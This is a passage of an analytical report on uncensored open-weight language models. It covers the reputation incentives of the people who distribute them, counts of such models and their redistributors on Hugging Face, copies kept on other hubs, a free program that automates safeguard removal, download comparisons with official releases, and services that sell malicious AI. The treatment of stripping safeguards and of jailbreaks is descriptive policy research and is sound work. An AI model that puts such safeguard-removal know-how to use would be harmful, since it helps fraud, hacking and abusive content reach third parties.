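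It is less clear how long that value lasts. *Dealing with Uncertainty* studies what happened after one of the two dominant drug platforms suddenly disappeared. Sellers who re-entered the trade had to start with a new rating, and average prices fell by up to 9%. A 1% higher rating went with a 1% higher price. Ratings and prices recovered after about three months. Sellers whom buyers had identified as good earned $1,650 more per week, so losing that advantage completely for thirteen weeks would cost about $21,000. A vendor holding more than that in customers' payments might do better to steal the money and start again. But these sellers had lost their ratings through no fault of their own, and loyal customers may have recognised some of them, so a known cheat would probably take longer to recover.

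Such interruptions are common. *Reputation transferability across contexts* (Norbutas, Corten and Ruiter, 2020) notes that darknet markets rarely operate for more than a year, after which buyers and sellers move elsewhere in large numbers. A vendor who expects a closure has little reason to stay honest in the final weeks unless their rating can move with them. Model makers can keep a reputation more easily, because they can use one pseudonym on several hubs and earlier users still have the files.

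### People who sell malicious AI services

Some people charge for access to a model that will help with crime. A study known as *Malla*, short for malicious LLM (large language model) applications, examined 212 real cases. According to the summary in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), these services wrote phishing emails, created fake websites and generated code for attacks, and the *Malla* researchers identified eight language models behind them. Some sellers relied on uncensored models that they could have obtained for free, so they were largely selling convenience.

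Lin and colleagues searched seven directories of AI tools and found 188 web-based applications, 52 of which ran on uncensored models. One of these, a role-play service, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. If half of them paid, it would take in about $140,000 a month. An operator with that kind of income has a lot to lose if customers leave. But those customers are paying for a model that goes along with their requests, so its compliance is unlikely to drive them away.

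The researchers also searched three underground forums and found 32 listings related to uncensored models. Experienced members were showing newcomers how to build cheap substitutes for the paid criminal services. A free substitute limits what a seller can charge, and a seller with a low price has little premium to lose. By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, such a seller will take the money and deliver something poor. We would therefore expect a good deal of fraud in this trade. Its immediate victims would be aspiring criminals, and the people they meant to target would benefit from phishing kits that don't work.

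### What takes the place of the price

Most people who publish derivative models charge nothing. In Klein and Leffler's model, a seller who earns no price premium always cheats, so either something other than money keeps these people honest or they have little to gain from cheating, and probably both are true.

| Quantity | Darknet vendor | Person who gives models away |
|---|---|---|
| π: what a good name brings each period | Higher prices, faster sales | Downloads, followers, donations, job offers, esteem |
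| g: the gain from cheating once | Payment for bad or missing goods | Hours saved by not testing; for an attacker, access to users' computers |
| A: the cost of a new name | Low prices, free samples | Months of useful uploads |
| d: the weight of the future | Falls if the market may close | Falls if the hub may delete the account or its owner is losing interest |

Esteem may be the most important of these for a hobbyist. Brennan and Pettit (2004), writing about the internet, assume that people want others to think well of them and dislike it when others think badly of them. People who use a pseudonym still care what others think, since they still read the comments.

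Small rewards are enough to prevent carelessness but not a profitable attack. Suppose an uploader would pay $20 a month to keep their standing, with d = 0.95 per month. The standing is then worth $380 in future months. Skipping ten hours of tests on a new model would save time the uploader values at $200, which isn't worth the risk of losing that standing. But that risk would not deter someone who could make $5,000 by hiding malicious code in a popular file, and hubs have had to deal with malware.

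Download counts are also a cruder signal than eBay's ratings. Buyers rate a seller after the goods arrive, but a download shows only that someone wanted the file, not that they kept it.

Shapiro's point about hidden qualities suggests that uploaders are more likely to keep promises that users can easily check. A user can find out whether an uncensored derivative answers everything by asking it a few questions that the official release refuses. It is much harder to tell whether the alteration has made the model slightly worse at arithmetic or more likely to invent facts. Reputation among users should therefore do more to keep models obedient than to keep them accurate, even if users want both.

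For an anonymous copy on a throwaway account, π and A are both about zero.

### Harm to users and harm to third parties

Darknet buyers rate the purity of a drug and the speed of delivery, but people who live where gangs fight over the supply can't leave a rating. Similarly, users praise an uncensored model for following instructions, while someone who receives a fraudulent email written with it never visits the model's page and probably doesn't know a model was involved. Lin and colleagues say that Hugging Face does not actively prevent people from publishing uncensored models and intervenes only when users report them. People who went looking for such a model have little reason to report it.

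Patient vendors cheat less than impatient ones because cheating a customer brings a single gain followed by later losses. Patience doesn't discourage a maker from publishing a model that never refuses in the same way, because users continue to appreciate the model.

If that appreciation is worth b per period to the maker, outsiders' disapproval costs the maker w per period, and both are constant, the maker compares b/(1 − d) with w/(1 − d), where d is the discount factor. The denominators cancel, so the choice depends only on whether b is larger than w. A long-lived pseudonym therefore gives a model maker no extra reason to consider third parties, although it gives a drug vendor a reason to be honest. It may even make the maker less likely to consider them, since b is higher for an account with more followers.

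Ratings can also increase harm to outsiders by making a harmful trade run smoothly. Resnick and colleagues point out that if buyers can't distinguish good sellers from bad ones, bad sellers drive out the good and the market shrinks. That would be a loss in a market for postcards, but most people outside a market for heroin or phishing services would welcome it. The order that Przepiorka and colleagues found was cooperation between buyers and sellers of illegal drugs, which is compatible with more drugs being sold.

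Where users and third parties want the same thing, as with Gemma's invented allegation, ratings protect outsiders as a side effect.

Buyers may also care about third parties for their own sake. The magazine Nautilus found darknet vendors who advertised their drugs as "fair trade", "organic" or "conflict-free". One opium seller promised that customers would be supporting local farmers in Guatemala rather than violent cartels. Presumably such claims attract some buyers, so ratings may partly reflect how a vendor's business affects people other than the customer.

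But a buyer has almost no way to check where the opium came from. In Shapiro's terms, γ is close to 1, and making the claim is far cheaper than living up to it. Model makers could make a more credible promise of this sort. If someone published a model that answered nearly everything but refused requests for sexual material about children, anyone could download it and test that it does. Whether this would improve the model's reputation depends on how many of its users care about that refusal.

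### Distributors who can be identified

For some distributors, w is not small. Someone who uploads under their real name can't discard it, and Friedman and Resnick remark that changing identity offline often involves "national governments and cosmetic surgery". A graduate student who hopes to work for an AI company may hesitate to publish a model that the company would find embarrassing. But altering a model well takes skill, which might impress a different employer. The effect of career concerns therefore depends on the views of prospective employers, who may disagree with the public or with each other.

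Pseudonymous distributors may also have careers that would suffer if someone found out who they are. If a distributor has a 2% chance each year of being identified and would then lose $50,000 in earnings, continuing to publish has an expected cost of $1,000 a year. The hobbyist above, whose standing was worth $20 a month, would gain only $240 a year by continuing, so would be better off stopping. The same chance of exposure matters very little to someone with no career to lose.

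This is the best argument against the claim that public blame can't affect pseudonymous distributors. It holds even if no one is exposed, as long as the risk is real and the person takes it seriously. However, the numbers are invented, and any estimate of how many distributors have such careers would be a guess, because the pseudonyms hide that information.

The threat of exposure also weakens over time. Someone who has published fifty uncensored models gains little safety by withholding the fifty-first, because exposure would link them to the other fifty anyway. Tirole's corrupt officials stay corrupt for a similar reason, because they have less to protect once their records are stained. Fear of exposure should therefore do more to discourage people from starting than to persuade established distributors to stop.

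Those who stop are the people with the most to lose. Those who remain have no career at stake or, like the developer NPR interviewed, are not put off by condemnation. A departure makes less difference to users if someone else already offers the same files, which is more likely when many people distribute them than when a few accounts distribute most of them.

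## Counts of uncensored models and their copies

10a Labs counted the accounts that made or copied uncensored derivative models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. It counted accounts that alter models separately from accounts that repost them.

### How researchers find the models

10a Labs searched the hub for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, that tend to appear in the names and descriptions of uncensored models, and collected everything that 15 known producers had published. This gave 17,727 candidates. 10a Labs then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them and rejected 30% as false positives. The remaining 12,360 consisted of 3,471 originals (derivatives whose uploader changed the safety behaviour), 8,164 compressed redistributions of somebody else's altered model, 547 merges and 178 datasets for harmful training.

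GPT-5 labeled the entries in a single pass and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown. Lin and colleagues, who had to solve the same problem for their study of criminal uses, provide a rough guide. They tested several ways of identifying uncensored models on 2,436 models whose developers had described them clearly, half with safeguards and half without. Searching for telltale words gave the right answer 74% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.3 got 85% right by reading the descriptions, and 88% of the models it labeled uncensored were. If GPT-5 did no better, about 1,450 of the 12,360 entries don't belong in the count. GPT-5 is a stronger model, so the number of wrong entries is probably lower.

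Lin and colleagues' own method was about 99% accurate on this test. It links each model to its training data and the models it was derived from, and a neural network infers the model's status partly from the models and datasets linked to it. For example, one model's page gave no information about safeguards but listed a training set known to contain harmful content. However, the test's correct answers came from developers' descriptions, so the 99% partly measures agreement with their claims.

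A search by name misses models that nobody advertises as uncensored, but this gap matters less because most users also look for models by name.

### Why the totals differ

Journalists have mostly counted models by the hub's own labels. NPR found over 6,000 models under one common label in spring 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 for July, using three labels.

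| Source | Date of the count | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Any language model without safeguards, and copies | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Published October 2025 | Repositories of safety-modified models | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets | 12,360 |
| NPR | Spring 2026 | Models under one label | Over 6,000 |
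| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models under any of three labels | Over 6,500 |

The figures in this table are not reliable evidence of a trend. Lin and colleagues' total is high for its date because it includes models that never had safeguards, among them an official release from the French company Mistral AI. NPR's tenfold increase covers only one method of alteration, which became popular after researchers described it in 2024, so the increase partly reflects makers switching from older methods.

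These numbers are small compared with the whole hub, which held over 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to Kurfürst's *Modely na Hugging Face svlékají ženy i děti bez jejich souhlasu* (2026), a Czech news report. The 12,360 entries would be about 0.4% of that total, although it includes speech, image and many other models that don't compete with chatbots.

### Producers and redistributors

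10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that had produced an original uncensored model and at least 1,011 that had redistributed one. Only 24% of the producers did both. About 61% of producers published just one model, while 22 accounts made 31% of the originals, an average of about 49 each.

Redistribution is much more concentrated. Three accounts posted 52% of the compressed copies, and the largest alone posted 36%. A self-described team runs that account with partial automation and takes public requests, which have generated about 3,000 discussions. Its output therefore depends on what users request as well as what producers release.

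The 3,471 originals have 8,164 copies, an average of 2.4 each. But one producer's 192 originals account for about 1,800 of those copies, more than nine each, while the other producers' originals average just under two. Each repository also counts as a separate copy, so if one account posts the same model in two formats, that adds two copies, and both disappear if the account does.

Copying does more than production to keep a model available. The original is often too large for an ordinary computer, so it reaches most potential users only after someone has compressed it. The compressed copy sits in a different account, so it stays up if the producer deletes the original or the hub closes the producer's account. Lin and colleagues found that compressed copies made up three quarters of the uncensored models they counted, and that compression barely changed how often models refused.

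### What deleting a few accounts would achieve

10a Labs concludes from these figures that removing redistributors would achieve more than deleting original models, which does little because copies remain elsewhere. It calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply because a few redistributors post most of the copies.

The two conclusions are hard to reconcile in one case. The account that disappeared from Hugging Face after the data collection was the second-largest redistributor, with 936 copies. If its models survived elsewhere, as 10a Labs says, then losing 11% of all redistributions at once made little difference, and redistribution isn't much of a bottleneck. If many of them became hard to find, copying protects models less well than 10a Labs claims. 10a Labs doesn't report how many of the models are still available, or whether Hugging Face removed the account or its owner closed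 it.

Deleting the three largest accounts would reduce the number of copies from 8,164 to 3,959, or from 2.4 per original to 1.1. This average doesn't show whether users could still find at least one copy of the model they want. Nearly all the models would remain available in a size that fits on a laptop if other accounts have compressed them too, but a large part of the collection would not if the three accounts mostly compress models that nobody else does. Someone could investigate this by checking how many of the 936 missing copies had a substitute when they disappeared, and how many gained one in the following months.

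Even in the bad case, the effect on existing models would probably be temporary, because the originals would still be there and compressing a model takes no special skill. Lin and colleagues note that Hugging Face offers a service for it. The largest account's work would be harder to replace, and new models would reach people with ordinary computers more slowly until somebody else took over its requests. Pressure on the big redistributors should therefore do more to slow the spread of new models than to remove old ones.

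The three accounts also differ in how much they would lose by giving up uncensored models. Uncensored models make up 80% of the largest account's output and 74% of what the vanished account had posted, but only a small share of the third account's more than 26,000 models. The third account could drop them and keep nearly all its followers, but it supplies only 4% of the copies. It also describes itself as part of the largest account's team, so the three accounts may be two operations, one of which is responsible for 40% of all redistributions.

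In two recent cases Hugging Face removed files and left accounts in place. In October 2026 it took down a model advertised for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered another altered version of the same official release. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* (2026) reports that most of the accounts from its earlier investigation of deepfake tools still existed, although Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content. So there is little evidence yet of what would happen if Hugging Face systematically removed accounts.

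### Copies on other hubs

Deleting a model from Hugging Face doesn't remove copies on other hubs. Lin and colleagues searched five other hubs for the 11,598 models they had identified and found 3,826, or 33%. OpenCSG had 2,473, ModelScope 1,670, Kaggle 83, John Snow Labs 78 and WiseModel one. These figures add up to 4,305, so at most 479 models were on more than one of these hubs.

The models' pages on these hubs listed Hugging Face as the source. Smaller hubs often mirror its models to enlarge their own catalogues, so they probably copied many of these models without making any decision about uncensored models in particular. A model deleted from Hugging Face can therefore remain available elsewhere even if no one meant to preserve it.

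The 33% figure could be too low or too high. Lin and colleagues searched for the original author and model name, which misses renamed copies. But their list also includes well-known official releases that never had safeguards, which other hubs would have had reason to host anyway, so the share for uncensored derivatives alone could be lower.

OpenCSG and ModelScope, which host nearly all of these copies, are both Chinese, so American politicians and customers have less influence over them than over Hugging Face. However, when Lin and colleagues sent their findings to all six platforms, OpenCSG and WiseModel replied that they would use the findings to improve their services. These promises are weaker evidence that the platforms respond to criticism than deleting the copies would have been. Still, OpenCSG, the largest of the five mirrors, made its promise after a private message from researchers,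 without a public scandal.

### What passes down a family tree

Copying preserves models but adds little variety. Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from a field in which uploaders record the model they started from. Compressed copies seldom have descendants in these trees. Fine-tuned models have them more often, and some lineages span almost 40 generations. A merge has several parents, so it joins separate families.

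Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models to trace the drift towards permissive licences. The licence changed in 15% of the pairs. For any two licences, they counted the changes in each direction and noted which direction was more common. They then looked for the ordering of the 20 most frequent licences that matched as many of these directions as possible. The ordering they found matched 132 out of 140, whereas even the best ordering would match only about half if the changes were random.

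Google's Gemma licence comes first in that ordering. It requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include Google's terms, and it forbids uses such as sexual chatbots. Gemma derivatives with a different licence most often use Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such conditions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement.

Derivatives tend to list far fewer languages than their parents do, usually a few that include English. A derivative's model card is about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards with a phrase indicating that software wrote the card. A model's page is likely to contain less information the further the model is from its official release, so a search of names and descriptions presumably misses more of the distant descendants.

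No metadata field records whether a model refuses requests. Successive derivatives might lose refusals, as they lose restrictive licences, or they might keep them through many rounds of fine-tuning because nobody bothered to remove them.

Every uncensored derivative comes from a model that an organisation chose to publish. 10a Labs traced 57% of its entries to Western models, mostly Meta's Llama, and 38% to Chinese models, mostly Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese models' share of new production rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since been between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs thinks producers turned to Qwen because it was widely used, not because they preferred Chinese models. Some leading producers still work mainly with Western models.

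This limits how much pressure on any one company could achieve. If public blame persuaded Meta to stop publishing weights, producers could still use Qwen and every version of Llama already released. Pressure would have more effect if it led the main Chinese and Western developers to publish models whose safeguards were harder to remove.

### Faster production

In late 2025 a developer released a free program that automates the removal of safeguards, which had previously taken some expertise. Producers uploaded about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Those who used the program made an average of 4.6 models each, compared with 3.5 and 2.1 for those who used two older methods.

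The program explains much of this increase, but probably not all of it. It accounted for 55.5% of originals in its first month and 54% in early 2026. At that rate, roughly 150 originals a month came from other methods, still well above 89. Some of those may also have been made with the program, since 21% of originals carry no indication of how they were made. Uploads were also growing before the program existed. Lin and colleagues, who included compressed copies, counted 42 new models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025.

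The program's author told the Financial Times that people had made over 3,500 models with it, according to *FT*, The Insider's Russian-language summary from May 2026. 10a Labs' percentages imply only about 800 by early March, and two more months at the same pace would add fewer than 400. The program's author may be counting redistributions, or models that 10a Labs missed.

Automation makes a pseudonym less valuable to its owner, because a newcomer can quickly build a respectable collection of models and a lost account is easier to replace. It also makes deletions less effective, since a user who can't find an altered model can make one, though that takes more effort than downloading a finished file. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that there is a difference between criminals removing safeguards themselves and a hub offering such models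 to everyone.

### Applications and ease of installation

If copies matter because they make models easy to run, the software people build on uncensored models should depend more on how easy the models are to install than on how many there are. 10a Labs searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for such software and found 1,643 projects that use or recommend an uncensored model.

People were creating about 30 of these projects a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, and 10a Labs connects it with the growth of Ollama's library, a hub designed to make installation simple. About 43% of the projects mention Ollama in their instructions, and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of models powers 30% of the projects, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to its being available by default in Ollama's library. The surge in originals can't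 have started the rise in projects, which began several months before the automated program appeared.

The timing is weak evidence at best, because programmers may have been starting more AI projects of every kind in 2025, and 10a Labs has no comparison group of projects built on ordinary models. The dominance of one family is better evidence. Almost a third of the projects relied on models that a popular library made convenient, even though producers had uploaded thousands of alternatives. The selection of models in such a library could therefore affect developers more than deleting many obscure files would.

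The number of harmful projects is less certain. 10a Labs classified 411 projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on the absence of safeguards, and called the rest ambiguous. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review 1,045 GitHub projects, 229 of which used uncensored models. They classified only 14 of these 229 as malicious, all of them for "not safe for work" role-play or storytelling, including one that imitates Hitler, and described most of the 229 as benign in purpose. The two studies used different search terms and definitions, and 10a Labs relied on an AI classifier, so the 25% is quite uncertain.

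Most of the projects have also attracted little interest. All the projects together have about 11,600 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. More than a third of those stars belong to 109 projects that use one producer's models. The other projects average about five stars each.

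## Download and usage data: do uncensored versions outcompete official releases?

Official releases are downloaded far more than uncensored derivatives. Downloads are the closest thing to a public measure of demand, whereas counts of models on Hugging Face include many uploads that may have hardly any users. It is less clear whether official releases also lead for uses they tend to refuse. Some official releases had no safeguards in the first place, and the comparison depends heavily on whether these are counted as official or uncensored.

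### A keyword search and its total

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for eighteen words and word stems that people use for models without safeguards. By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories (folders that each hold a model's files) on 1,303 accounts. The repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single official release from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 38.4 million.

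Hugging Face gave no download figure for 837 of the repositories. If people downloaded those as often as the others, the total would rise from 43.1 million to about 48 million. But the search terms included "roleplay", and a model trained to stay in character may refuse dangerous requests as often as its parent. Sokhansanj stored the results for each term separately, so someone could recount without the role-play models. The 43.1 million figure is probably too high, unless many popular uncensored derivatives match none of the eighteen terms.

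A few accounts served most of these downloads. The top 20 hosted 54% of the repositories and served 85.8% of the downloads, and the top five served 60.6%. The 1,283 accounts outside the top 20 held nearly 4,000 repositories, averaging roughly 1,500 downloads per repository. Hosting many models doesn't fully explain this concentration. The account with the most repositories had 18.5% of them and 21.5% of the downloads, so its models were downloaded only slightly more than average.

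### How the definition changes the total

Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 models, which averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. That is four times Sokhansanj's total, although they counted only a third more models and did so slightly earlier.

Much of the gap arises because Lin and colleagues included models that never had safeguards. One of these is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an official Mistral AI release with over 19 million downloads. It is a base model, meaning that its developer pretrained it but did not train it to hold a conversation or refuse requests, so it had no safeguards to remove. Developers often download a base model to fine-tune it for their own purposes, so its popularity is poor evidence that people were looking for a model without refusals.

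Twenty-five of the models Lin and colleagues studied had more than a million downloads each. Mistral's model had 19 million and the other 24 had at least a million each, so together they had at least 43 million, as many as all 8,608 repositories Sokhansanj studied.

Without Mistral's model, about 160 million remain. Some of these probably belong to derivatives of base models. Lin and colleagues describe one that was fine-tuned from Mistral-7B-v0.1 on three datasets deliberately stripped of safety-related content. Its name doesn't indicate this, so a keyword search would probably miss it. People who chose it may have wanted a good conversational model and never noticed that it didn't refuse any requests.

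Lin and colleagues tested 84 randomly chosen models from their set and found that all were uncensored, so the share of models in the set wrongly classed as uncensored is probably below 4%. Their count is therefore a good estimate of how many unguarded models are in circulation. But it is poorly suited to showing whether altered versions draw users away from official releases, because it includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, which is an official release.

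The developer who told the Financial Times that people had made over 3,500 models with his safeguard-removal program also claimed 13 million downloads for those models. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Financial Times report as carried by The Irish Times, mentions no independent check, and the developer has an interest in a high number. But the claim isn't implausible, since it works out at about 3,700 downloads per model over a few months at most, below Sokhansanj's average of about 5,500.

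The same developer said he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If that is typical, official releases have almost no head start, so something else must explain their lead.

### What a download measures

Lambert and Brand (2026) track about 1,500 leading open-weight models for *The ATOM Report*. They explain that Hugging Face counts any request to the server holding a model's files as a download, including requests from scripts. Hugging Face publishes no per-user figures. Sokhansanj points out that someone who runs a model on a new device or newly rented server may download it again, which raises the count each time.

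Download counts can misrepresent how much a model is used. Suppose a company's automated software tests download a small official model 50 times a day without anyone asking it a question, while a role-play website downloads an uncensored derivative once and serves it to 14,000 people. After a year, the official model would have about 18,000 downloads and the derivative would have one.

These errors affect the counts for both official and uncensored models, and it is hard to say which gain more. Lambert and Brand think that automated testing and bots inflate the figures for small models in particular, which would favour popular official releases such as Qwen's. But downloads understate the use of an official release when a large company downloads it once and runs it for thousands of customers. A hobbyist who tries ten uncensored derivatives in an evening and keeps one adds ten downloads to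 the uncensored total.

Many people also download a model and never put it to serious use. In a Mozilla survey of developers, only 51% of those using open models had got one into production, compared with 63% for closed models, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026).

Automation is making all such counts harder to interpret. About one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face in September 2026 came from software that identified itself as an AI agent. That figure is from 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report. Agents that create repositories presumably download models too.

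Sokhansanj's results on compression also cast doubt on the idea that ordinary users mostly get these models as compressed redistributions. More than half of the models he found were in a format designed for home computers, but the uncompressed and 16-bit versions had the most downloads. Many of the downloads may have come from developers, rented servers and people making further derivatives. However, Sokhansanj inferred compression from a repository's labels and classed models without such labels as uncompressed, so some of the difference could be due to misclassification.

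Hugging Face is also only one source of models. Sokhansanj mentions Civitai, ModelScope and GitHub as alternatives but considers them far less important. His list omits Ollama's library, which many of the GitHub projects that 10a Labs found rely on. The library's absence from the data makes the comparison less certain, but it distributes official releases too, so the gap doesn't clearly favour either side.

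### Total use

Lambert and Brand's figures allow a rough estimate of uncensored derivatives' share of downloads. At the start of September 2025, about a week before Sokhansanj's search ended, the official Qwen models had 325.4 million downloads and Meta's Llama models had 323.7 million.

| Models counted | Date | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone | September 2025 | 38.4 million |
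| Sokhansanj: repositories found by keyword | September 2025 | 43.1 million |
| Lin and colleagues: models without safeguards, some of them official | July 2025 | About 179 million |
| Models made with one program, by its developer's account | May 2026 | 13 million |
| Lambert and Brand: official Qwen and Llama models | September 2025 | 649 million |

For every download of a model in Sokhansanj's set, there were about fifteen downloads of official models from these two families. The real ratio is probably higher, because the 649 million figure excludes Google, Mistral AI, DeepSeek and every other company, and because Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from the older data. For uncensored derivatives to match official releases in hours of use, each of their downloads would have to lead to at least fifteen times as many hours on average. Some enthusiasts may well use their models that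 heavily compared with automated tests that download a model without using it. But an average difference that large seems unlikely, particularly since official releases are also the ones that companies run for large numbers of customers.

Uncensored derivatives could have far fewer downloads than official models and still be gaining share, which would mean a positive s in the update rule for selection. Lambert and Brand's download total for official models rose sixfold in a year, from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026. (They also give a total of over 3 billion for the same models, but their regional totals add up to 2.04 billion.) Uncensored derivatives would have had to grow more than sixfold in that year to increase their share.

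Uncensored versions don't appear to have outcompeted official releases. The official Qwen and Llama models gained about 770 million downloads between September 2025 and March 2026. The program whose developer claimed 13 million downloads produced slightly more than half of new uncensored originals, by 10a Labs' count. If the other new originals were equally popular, the total would be about 25 million downloads, or 3% of what the two official families gained in a period of similar length. This estimate is weak evidence because it leaves out continuing downloads of older uncensored models and relies on an unchecked claim. Sokhansanj designed the search so that anyone can rerun it, and a second count with the same search terms would give a much better estimate of s.

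The number of derivatives also indicates that people adapt Qwen mainly for reasons other than uncensoring it. By November 2026 people had built more than 170,000 models on Qwen, according to 凤凰网's summary. 10a Labs had traced 38% of its 12,360 entries, or about 4,700, to Chinese models, mostly Qwen. Even if that number had doubled by November, it would be only about one in eighteen of the Qwen derivatives.

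Refusals have not stopped official models from spreading either. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with a target for models of its size and age. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to refuse dangerous requests, but its downloads still reached roughly 17 to 20 times the target.

This is most likely because refusals rarely matter to the people downloading the models. Someone who wants to sort invoices or translate emails will almost never get one, so an uncensored derivative offers them nothing extra and may have worse documentation. Researchers also add to the demand for standard models, since those who want others to repeat their experiments have good reason to pick a well-known one. 凤凰网 reports that at the latest editions of three large AI conferences, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones.

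### Models that companies run for others

Download counts leave out people who use an open-weight model on someone else's servers. OpenRouter's data covers some of this use. The service passes developers' requests to many hosted models and publishes how many tokens each one handles. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter on 3 October 2025 and found one uncensored model among the 529 on offer. This count doesn't show how much that model was used, but rankings from the following year make it seem unlikely that it was very popular. Open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025 and more than half by mid-2026, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026), a Japanese article on Mozilla's report. The five most used models in June 2026 were all open-weight models from companies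 that train their own. DeepSeek V4 Flash was first with 18.4 trillion tokens, followed by models from Xiaomi, Tencent and MiniMax. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the most used closed model, was sixth with 9 trillion.

The fifth model handled 11 trillion tokens under the name Owl Alpha before it was revealed on 30 June to be LongCat-2.0, from the Chinese company Meituan. Developers were therefore at least willing to use a model without knowing who made it. If Owl Alpha had misbehaved in public during those weeks, critics could have blamed only OpenRouter.

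OpenRouter and the companies behind it have reputations and paying customers, so the near absence of uncensored models may reflect what they are willing to offer more than what users want. People who want to ask embarrassing or illegal questions also have a reason to avoid a service that could record them. The 1 in 529 figure is good evidence that uncensored derivatives are rare on branded servers, but little evidence of how common they are on private machines.

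OpenRouter also doesn't represent AI use in general. In the week to 3 December 2026, Chinese companies' models handled 73% of its tokens and American ones 19%. But American models accounted for 81% of AI app downloads in the third quarter of the year, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who compare prices, while the general public uses apps. Uncensored derivatives have a much smaller share of total use, including ChatGPT and Gemini, than any comparison among open-weight models suggests.

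Lambert and Brand write that the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads. The correlation holds for countries, since Chinese models overtook American ones on both measures during 2025, but it holds less well for individual companies. Qwen leads by far in downloads, largely because of its small models, whereas DeepSeek had the largest share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2026, at 31%. Meta's share of those tokens fell from 37% to zero within a year, although people kept downloading Llama and building on it. The zero means only that no Llama model was among the ten most used, since OpenRouter supplied data for no others. Still, a model can disappear from one measure and remain common on another, and this is most likely for uncensored derivatives.

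These figures also don't capture some use that moves away from hosted services, and that use doesn't require an uncensored derivative. @IT reports Mozilla's finding that at least eight jurisdictions have restricted hosted AI services, and that companies responded by banning the service while continuing to run the same weights on their own computers.

### Uses that official releases refuse

The comparison changes for tasks that official releases won't perform. Lin and colleagues found 188 web applications in directories of AI tools and identified 543 language models behind them, of which 173 (32%) were uncensored. The applications that ran on the uncensored models offered erotic role-play and storytelling, unrestricted chat, help with hacking, and malicious code.

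That is far higher than OpenRouter's 1 in 529. Part of the difference comes from Lin and colleagues' wider definition, which counts an unaltered base model as uncensored, but more of it probably comes from where they looked. Their 32% suggests that operators often choose uncensored models when customers are paying for answers that other models refuse, though it isn't the share across all AI applications. Even here, about two thirds of the models were not confirmed as uncensored. The 173 also trace back to only 98 open-source models, compared with the 11,598 that Lin and colleagues found on Hugging Face.

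There is little evidence about private use beyond anecdotes. NPR's report on altered models mentions several X accounts whose owners said they had used such models to make pornography. It also describes a cybercrime forum where someone who wanted help with scam calls was referred to a program that removes safeguards. Such reports show that people try these things, but not how many do.

In a niche like this, an uncensored derivative barely competes with the official release, which is no use to someone whose request it refuses. It competes with other uncensored derivatives and with jailbreaks, prompts that trick an ordinary model into answering. Sokhansanj notes that jailbreaks take expertise to write and that a provider can block them, while an altered model goes on answering. This makes altered models considerably more useful to people with little technical skill. Uncensored derivatives can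 therefore dominate these uses while hardly appearing in the totals, and a fall in their overall share wouldn't show that fewer people were using them for fraud or sexual material.

The large redistributors post both ordinary and uncensored models, so a researcher could compare downloads of one official release with those of its uncensored derivatives, all compressed in the same way by the same account. This would hold the format constant and be a much fairer comparison than setting Qwen's total downloads against those of every model with "uncensored" in its name.

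Some people also leave their home servers open to the internet by mistake. A scan of these servers can list the models installed on them, which avoids counting the same download many times. But it misses properly protected servers, and people with something to hide may be more likely to protect theirs.

### Image generators

Sokhansanj left image generators out of his study because he expected them to follow a different pattern. They tend to have far fewer weights than language models, so people more commonly run and alter them at home. He adds that people routinely use them to make pornographic images and fraudulent deepfakes, and that local use is harder to track. Demand for sexual material is also more central to image generation than to a tool that mostly writes code and summaries. Uncensored versions could therefore account for a much larger share of use among image generators than among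 language models.

The obvious test case is Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image generators from Stability AI. For version 2, released in November 2022, the company filtered sexual images out of the training data. This goes further than teaching a model to refuse, because a model trained on few images of naked bodies draws them badly even when it doesn't refuse. Users complained loudly, and within weeks Stability AI released version 2.1, trained with a looser filter. Version 1.5 was still available to anyone who preferred it.

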